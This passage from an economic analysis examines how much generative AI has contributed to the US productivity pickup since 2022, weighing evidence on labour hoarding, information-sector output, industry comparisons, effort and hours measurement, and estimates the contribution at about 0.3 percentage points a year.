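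None of these comparisons gives the effect on the whole economy, because they measure only the difference between groups. Suppose AI users and non-users each make up half of the economy and hours stay the same:

| Case | Output of users | Output of non-users | Difference | Estimate for the economy if non-users are unaffected | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users take customers from rivals | +6% | −2% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
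| No effect on non-users | +6% | 0% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Users' customers get better inputs | +6% | +2% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The study that found the largest difference between users and non-users covers the economy with the smallest gain. To get from that difference to the total gain, a researcher has to assume how much non-users gain or lose, because the comparison doesn't measure it. Economic historians faced the same problem with electric motors. The estimated 0.7 pp spillover from motors in the 1920s comes from scaling up a comparison between manufacturing industries.

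Adding up the gains also requires weighting each one by its share of the economy, and results from firms that volunteered for a study may not apply to the rest. Bontadini and colleagues point to an extreme case. A few companies make most of the world's investment in advanced AI models, so industry averages can mainly reflect those companies rather than the ordinary businesses that use their products.

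## Judging explanations of the US productivity pickup since 2022

US output per hour has grown about 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019, according to Philip Luck, who directs the economics programme at CSIS. Some economists see an early gain from AI in these figures. But output per hour also rises when firms let surplus staff go or work the remaining staff harder, and it appears to rise when statisticians undercount hours. Each cause should leave a different pattern across years and industries, so researchers can tell them apart, at least roughly.

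### How large the pickup is

The size of the pickup depends on the starting year. The San Francisco Fed estimates that business output per hour grew 2.5% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2026. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for private nonfarm business, which start in 2019, show a smaller change.

| Recent period | Growth, % a year | Earlier period | Growth, % a year | Pickup, pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
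| Since 2022 (CSIS) | 2.4 | 2013–19 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 (San Francisco Fed) | 2.5 | 2005–22 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2019–25 (BLS) | 2.2 | 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Output per hour fell by 1.6% in 2022, so an average that starts there includes the recovery from a bad year. Starting in 2019 avoids this, and the resulting 0.7 pp pickup is probably the fairer measure of the change in trend. Even the 1.1 pp pickup since 2022 falls a little short of statistical significance over three and a half years, given how much productivity growth usually varies from year to year.

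Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 but by 2.1% over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The yearly figure is the better guide. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributes most of that quarter's faster GDP growth to inventories, the goods that firms had made but not sold. These count as output, but a firm with a full warehouse may cut production before it cuts staff, and output per hour would then fall. The gain was also uneven, with manufacturing output per hour growing at an annual rate of only 0.3%, according to BLS's *Productivity* page.

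### Growth before and after generative AI

If generative AI caused the pickup, growth should have risen only after people began to use it at work. The official growth accounts split the recent years as follows, in percentage points a year:

| Period | Output per hour | Capital deepening | Labour composition | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
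| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Growth in output per hour averaged 2.2% a year over 2019–25 and about 2.0% a year over 2019–23, when few firms used generative AI. By 2023, output per hour was about 8% above its 2019 level, compared with 6% if it had grown at the old rate of 1.5% a year. This supports Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, who conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects factors at work before generative AI spread. Software, for example, was already contributing more to growth before 2023.

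Productivity growth was strongest in 2024, when AI use at work was growing quickly, so AI may have helped. But growth fell by 0.8 pp in 2025, mostly because TFP growth halved. Assuming workers saved no time with generative AI before the end of 2022, the increase in the share of hours they reported saving averaged about 0.7 pp a year in 2023 and 2024 and was 0.6 pp in 2025. That difference is too small to explain such a large slowdown in productivity growth.

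AI could also have raised productivity through capital investment, but the BLS's detailed capital figures, which end in 2024, show no surge by then. Information-processing equipment added 0.3 pp to the growth of total capital that year, down from 0.5 pp in 2022. Most of the spending on data centres came later, so it may help explain growth in 2025 and 2026 but not the start of the pickup.

Economists at the San Francisco Fed used a statistical model that sorts the past 70 years into periods of fast and slow productivity growth and estimates which kind the economy is in now. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of a fast period was 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on utilisation-adjusted TFP. They also ran the model with data only up to 1997, when the computer boom had already begun. The results were inconclusive then too, and output per hour again gave the higher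 probability. A boom could therefore be under way now, as they suggest, but a temporary rise would also produce mixed results.

### What the information sector could add

The most striking sign of AI in the official figures comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector rose 13.70% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, against 2.17% in the whole economy. But output per worker has long grown faster in this sector, averaging 7.68% a year since 2010, against 1.22% for the economy.

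The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but its effect on the national figure depends on its share of output. In early 2024 it produced about $585,000 per worker at constant prices, and the economy as a whole about $143,000. Its share of GDP was therefore 1.8% × 585 ÷ 143, or about 7%. At current prices the share is probably nearer 5%, because information prices have risen more slowly than others. Multiplying the sector's growth by its share gives its contribution, but the result depends on which part of the growth is counted:

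| Part of the sector's growth | Growth, % | Contribution with a 5% share, pp | With a 7% share, pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| The part above the whole economy's rate | 11.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The part above the sector's own average | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The information sector's usual fast growth was already part of the old trend, so only growth above the sector's own average helps explain a pickup. That extra growth added 0.3 to 0.4 pp to growth in output per worker across the whole economy, which was 0.95 pp above its average since 2010. The sector therefore accounts for roughly a third to 45% of that year's acceleration.

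This is a large contribution for such a small sector, but AI probably accounts for only part of it. If the sector's yearly growth typically varies by 4 points, it would exceed its average by at least 6 points about one year in 15 by chance. If the sector cut 3% of its jobs during the year, its output rose by only about 10%, and the gain to the economy was about 0.15 pp smaller than the table implies. Much of the sector sells software and cloud computing, so its growth is better evidence that companies are producing AI services than that hospitals or builders are getting more done with them.

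### Comparing industries by their use of AI

If firms are gaining from using AI, industries that use it heavily should have pulled ahead of the rest. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, tested this on 61 private industries. They used Census surveys to identify the sectors with the largest share of firms using AI in 2022, which were information, real estate, professional services, management of companies, and education. They then compared growth before and after the end of 2021, both in the 11 industries in these sectors and in the other 50.

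TFP growth in the AI-heavy industries rose by 2.1 percentage points a year relative to the others, and growth in output per hour rose by 1.3 points. The TFP result is strongly significant, and the result for output per hour only weakly so. The averages behind these gaps are more revealing:

| Average growth, % a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change, pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, AI-heavy industries | 2.91 | 2.99 | +0.08 |
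| Output per hour, other industries | 1.24 | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| TFP, AI-heavy industries | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |

Almost all of the gap in output per hour arose because growth stopped in the other industries, while in the AI-heavy ones it continued at nearly the same pace as before. Highfill and Samuels' method assumes that without AI, the AI-heavy industries would have slowed as much as the others. That is a strong assumption, because the aftermath of the pandemic probably affected restaurants and haulage firms very differently from software companies. And because growth in the AI-heavy industries barely changed, the result for output per hour can't explain why national growth sped up.

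The results depend on when researchers measure AI use. When Highfill and Samuels chose the AI-heavy sectors by their AI use in 2018, which added finance and dropped education, the gaps shrank to 0.9 points for TFP and 0.55 for output per hour. Neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. But in both versions, the AI-heavy industries relied less on extra labour for growth than the others did.

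The study is also a weak test of generative AI. The data end in 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The surveys included older tools such as speech recognition and machine vision, and a sector counted as AI-heavy if about 7% of its firms used any of them. In 2022 a quarter of firms didn't know whether they used AI. The study also gives every industry equal weight, regardless of size.

Kansas City Fed economists Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) find in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that productivity has grown faster in industries that have adopted more AI. But this explains little of the national pickup, most of which comes from a small set of industries. Both findings can hold if the industries that gained from AI are small or gained only modestly.

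The industries with the largest gains are mostly not the ones that surveys identify as heavy AI users. Total factor productivity (TFP) rose in 13 of 21 major industries in 2024, led by retail and farming, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). In 2025 it rose in only 7 of 19, led by wholesale trade, according to figures that Targeted News Service summarised in November 2026. A general-purpose technology should eventually raise productivity in a growing number of industries. But wholesalers and retailers could be using AI to manage stock and deliveries, much as retailers used computers in the 1990s.

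Professional and technical services, which include law, consulting and programming, fit the AI explanation better. TFP contributed 0.3 pp a year more to private business growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, and this industry accounted for 0.2 pp of the increase. It uses AI heavily, but half of the 2019–24 period came before ChatGPT.

### Labour hoarding

Firms sometimes keep staff they don't currently need, because they expect demand to recover and hiring again would be expensive. Economists call this labour hoarding. Suppose a warehouse employs 100 people to move 1,000 pallets a day when 95 could do it. If five people leave and the firm doesn't replace them, output per worker rises by 5.3% without any new technology. The gain happens only once, so growth returns to its old rate once the surplus staff have gone.

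Luck argues that labour hoarding explains most of the pickup. Labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output has grown at almost the same pace. These figures are consistent with either hoarding or AI, because firms that automate work also need fewer hours. Luck therefore compared industries using six measures of their exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Claude.

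None of the six AI measures predicted which industries cut hours most after 2022, or which had the largest acceleration in productivity up to 2024. How much an industry had held on to workers through 2021 did predict the later cuts in hours, even when Luck put it in the same regression as each AI measure. The AI measures still predicted nothing in those regressions.

This is good evidence that hoarding affected hours, but weaker evidence against AI. By the earlier calculation, detecting a gap of 1 pp a year between two halves of the economy's industries takes about eight years of data. With only 2023 and 2024, the gap would have to be about 2 pp to be detectable, which means an effect of 1 pp on the whole economy. Luck accepts that the test can rule out only effects large enough to change the productivity of whole industries. It would miss an AI contribution of 0.3 pp, which is much closer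 to what most estimates imply for those years.

Part of the hoarding result could also be a statistical artefact. If errors made an industry's hours look too high in 2021, the industry would appear to have kept too many workers, and its hours would appear to fall once the errors disappeared, even if its actual hours had not changed. Luck's comparison would be more convincing if it used a measure of hoarding that didn't rely on the same hours figures.

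Hoarding also fits some of the national figures poorly. If firms still had many surplus workers in 2023, output per hour should have been below its old trend, but it was about 2% above it. By 2026 firms had had several years to shed surplus staff, and hours had stopped falling, yet output per hour was still growing faster than its old trend. In the year to the second quarter, hours rose by 0.2% and output by 2.5%, according to BLS's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026).

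Luck's historical comparison is stronger. In the computer boom of 1995–2000, output grew about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and productivity rose along with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2009, productivity rose mainly because firms cut hours, and Luck thinks the current pickup looks more like the one after 2009. But firms today may also have fewer people to hire. If the workforce is barely growing, AI could raise output per hour without making total output grow faster.

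### People working harder

Luck reports that utilisation-adjusted TFP grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that almost none of the pickup came from better methods. In the San Francisco Fed's August update, it fell by 0.42% in the year to the second quarter. The quarterly figures, as annual rates in %, are:

| Quarter | Output per hour | TFP | Utilisation | Utilisation-adjusted TFP |
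|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.55 | 3.52 | 1.16 | 2.35 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.33 | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Q1 2026 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.32 | −2.13 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.20 | −0.34 | 1.85 | −2.19 |
| Average | 2.04 | 1.10 | 1.51 | −0.42 |

Taken literally, the table implies that people and machines worked about 1.5% harder over the year, which more than explains the growth in TFP. But an economy's methods rarely get worse, so a fall in adjusted TFP at a rate of more than 2% for half a year is probably mostly noise. Economists infer effort largely from changes in hours per worker, so errors in the hours data also distort the adjustment. One year of these figures is reasonable evidence against AI adding 2 pp to annual TFP growth, but it can't show whether AI adds 0 or 0.3 pp.

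Luck treats weak adjusted TFP as separate evidence for a cyclical explanation, but it overlaps with the evidence on hoarding. When a firm loses idle staff, the remaining staff are busier and utilisation rises. The adjusted figure also leaves out AI's contribution through capital, such as new data centres, and any gains hidden so far by the time firms spend on reorganisation.

### Fewer jobs than first reported

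Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the productivity gains from AI were finally visible. According to Fortune, he pointed to new data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which had cut its estimate of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. The economy had kept growing with far less hiring, so he reasoned that each worker must have been producing more. In March, the BLS lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. Imas, who had previously found no sign of AI in the national figures, now thought one was beginning to appear.

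The jobs figures are evidence that output per hour rose, but they don't show why. The revision removed about 400,000 jobs, or 0.25% of US employment, which would add only about 0.25 pp to one year's growth in output per hour. Later that month, statisticians also lowered their estimate of output growth in the last quarter of 2025 from 2.6% to 1.5%. Estimated growth in output per hour over the year fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Within weeks, these revisions had weakened much of the evidence that impressed optimists early in the year.

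The count of hours may be too low. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) notes that many firms include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to the BLS, but leave them out of their unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. The BLS uses the insurance reports to correct its job counts, so the correction may remove people who are working. This raises measured productivity growth only if the undercount is growing, as the Institute thinks it may have been in 2024 and 2025. If the number of missing workers grew by 500,000 a year, measured growth in output per hour would be about 0.3 pp too high.

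At about the same time, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation. According to Fortune, he also saw none in the profit margins or earnings forecasts of large US companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Profits are a useful check because a firm that cuts its costs with AI should earn more, at least until competition forces it to lower prices. In July, economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) still found limited signs of broad change in output and jobs, although financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI.

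### How much AI should have added by now

Task-based estimates give a ten-year total, so checking them against the pickup requires an assumption about how much of that total has already arrived. The table starts the ten years at the release of ChatGPT and compares two paths over the three and a half years to mid-2026. In the first, the gain arrives evenly, while in the second, adoption follows the slow start described earlier and a fifth of the gain has arrived by mid-2026.

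| Estimate | Output per hour after ten years | Gain by mid-2026, slow start | Gain by mid-2026, even pace | Average so far, pp a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, with extra capital | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Scaling-law estimate, after corrections | 9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 19.5% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 1.1 to 1.8 |

Productivity growth has been 1.1 pp a year faster since 2022, which has made output per hour about 3.9% higher than it would otherwise have been. If the gains from AI started slowly, Anthropic's first estimate implies the same 3.9%, but this is probably a coincidence. If AI explained the whole pickup, labor hoarding, better software and the recovery from 2022 would together have added nothing. If the gains instead came at an even pace, the estimate would imply that growth without AI had fallen to about 0.6% a year. It also assumes universal adoption,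 which is still a long way off.

Workers' reports of the time they save give a more direct estimate. By the second quarter of 2026, workers reported saving 2.2% of all hours, or about 0.6 pp a year since the end of 2022. The productivity gain is about 0.4 pp a year if firms haven't yet added capital, and a little under 0.3 pp if also only 70% of the saved time becomes measured output. The earlier calculation from the growth in AI chips gave a similar range, 0.25 pp for 2024 and nearly 0.6 pp for 2025. Adding the two estimates would double count, because the chips produce the time savings.

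Surveys of firms suggest that the lower figures are more realistic. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms and found widespread but shallow use of AI. Executives reported higher productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. This also matters for Luck's comparison of industries, because a firm that uses AI to sell more may not reduce its hours.

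Evidence from other countries could help separate AI's effect from causes specific to the United States. Between November 2025 and January 2026, central banks and researchers asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69% of their firms used AI. If use alone were enough to raise national productivity quickly, growth should have picked up in all four countries, not only in the United States. But the survey measured whether firms used AI, not how much they used it or what they gained, so it is a poor basis for estimating AI's effect on productivity in Britain or Europe.

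The best estimate is that AI has added roughly 0.3 pp a year to US output per hour since the end of 2022, about a quarter of the 1.1 pp pickup. Spread over 2019–25, the same time savings come to between 0.14 and 0.20 pp a year, a similar share of that period's 0.7 pp pickup. The contribution could be larger in the latest year, when faster growth than usual in the information sector alone may have added 0.3 to 0.4 pp. It could also be near zero, because the time savings are workers' own estimates.
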